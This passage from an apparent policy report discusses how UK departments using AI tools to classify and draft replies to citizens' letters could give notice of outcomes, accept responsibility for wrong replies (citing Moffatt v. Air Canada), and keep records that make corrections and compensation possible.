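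The UK ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, also advises organisations to explain the actual outcome to the person and not just repeat their privacy notice. Two sentences would tell the man enough to act, without explaining language models: "We have treated your letter as a complaint. If you want us to look again at a decision about your benefit, tell us by 1 October."

Sending a printed acknowledgement for each of the 25,000 documents Whitemail scans every day would cost about £3 million a year, assuming each one cost 50p. DWP could spend much less by writing only to people whose letters the tool has labelled as complaints, or by sending text messages. DWP would also learn about mistakes when people wrote back to correct the label.

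The woman needs a different notice. Any reply about whether someone qualifies could end with a note that it is general information and that only a claim leads to a decision the person can appeal. Officials could add the note to the template once, and the tool would then include it every time.

### Who answers for a wrong reply

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

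A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits government letters well. A reply sent in a department's name is the department's statement, whether an official or a language model wrote it. If an official approved the draft, the department has even less reason to blame the software. The department may have a claim against its supplier, but the recipient does not have to pursue the supplier to get an answer.

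A government is harder to hold to its mistakes than an airline. English courts can make a public body keep a clear and unqualified promise, which lawyers call a legitimate expectation, unless a strong enough public interest justifies breaking it. But an official's promise cannot override an Act of Parliament. If a letter wrongly tells someone that they qualify for a benefit, the Department for Work and Pensions still has no power to pay them that benefit. This protects public money, but someone who relied on the letter may have to ask for compensation instead.

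The woman cannot rely on a legitimate expectation either, because nobody promised her anything. She was entitled to the benefit all along, but because of the reply she lost the time in which she could have claimed it. She could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that DWP owed her a duty of care when it answered her. Courts are cautious about finding such a duty where Parliament has already set up a system of claims and appeals. Her best chance is probably to complain, since DWP can choose to compensate people who lose money through its poor administration, and the ombudsman can recommend that it does.

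### Records that make correction possible

Compensating the woman would not help others who received the same false statement about students. To find them, DWP would need four kinds of record.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| The tool's original draft | Shows whether the error came from the software or the official |
| The source passage and its version | Shows where the false line came from and when it was in use |
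| The official's edits and the letter as sent | Shows what the person was actually told |
| A list of everyone sent text based on that passage | Lets the department write to people who never complained |

Robodebt had no such list, because the department had not tagged the debts it raised by averaging. Carney explains that to find the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission, people had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so nobody knows how many people gave up after losing one.

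Dates in file names are not enough to keep track of versions. Three of the four briefing packs that the Department for Education lists as sources for its pilot have a month and year in the file name, and the fourth, on school admissions, has neither. A date also doesn't show whether the law has changed since. In April 2022 Australia's parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a jobseeker's payment in certain cases, but the automated system kept treating cancellation as compulsory. The Australian department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. A drafting tool could repeat an old rule for just as long unless somebody is responsible for withdrawing each passage when the rule changes.

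Departments also have to keep the records long enough for late challenges. A request for reconsideration can arrive up to 13 months after a decision, but the Foreign Office's triage tool stores its data for 60 days, and DWP deletes the data that Whitemail uses to classify documents. A log of case numbers, labels and passage versions would contain little personal data, so departments could keep it for longer. The letters are usually in the case files already.

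A correction should also make up for money lost through the delay. If DWP only sends the woman the right rule a year later, she can claim three months' arrears but is still £3,300 short. DWP would have to treat the date of her original question as the date of her claim or, if the law does not allow that, pay her the difference as compensation.

Software could do much of the work of finding others in the man's position. DWP keeps scanned letters in a document store for as long as its retention rules allow. A language model could search a year of letters labelled as complaints for those that also ask DWP to reconsider a decision. Officials could then check these letters and carry out the reviews that people had requested within the time limit.
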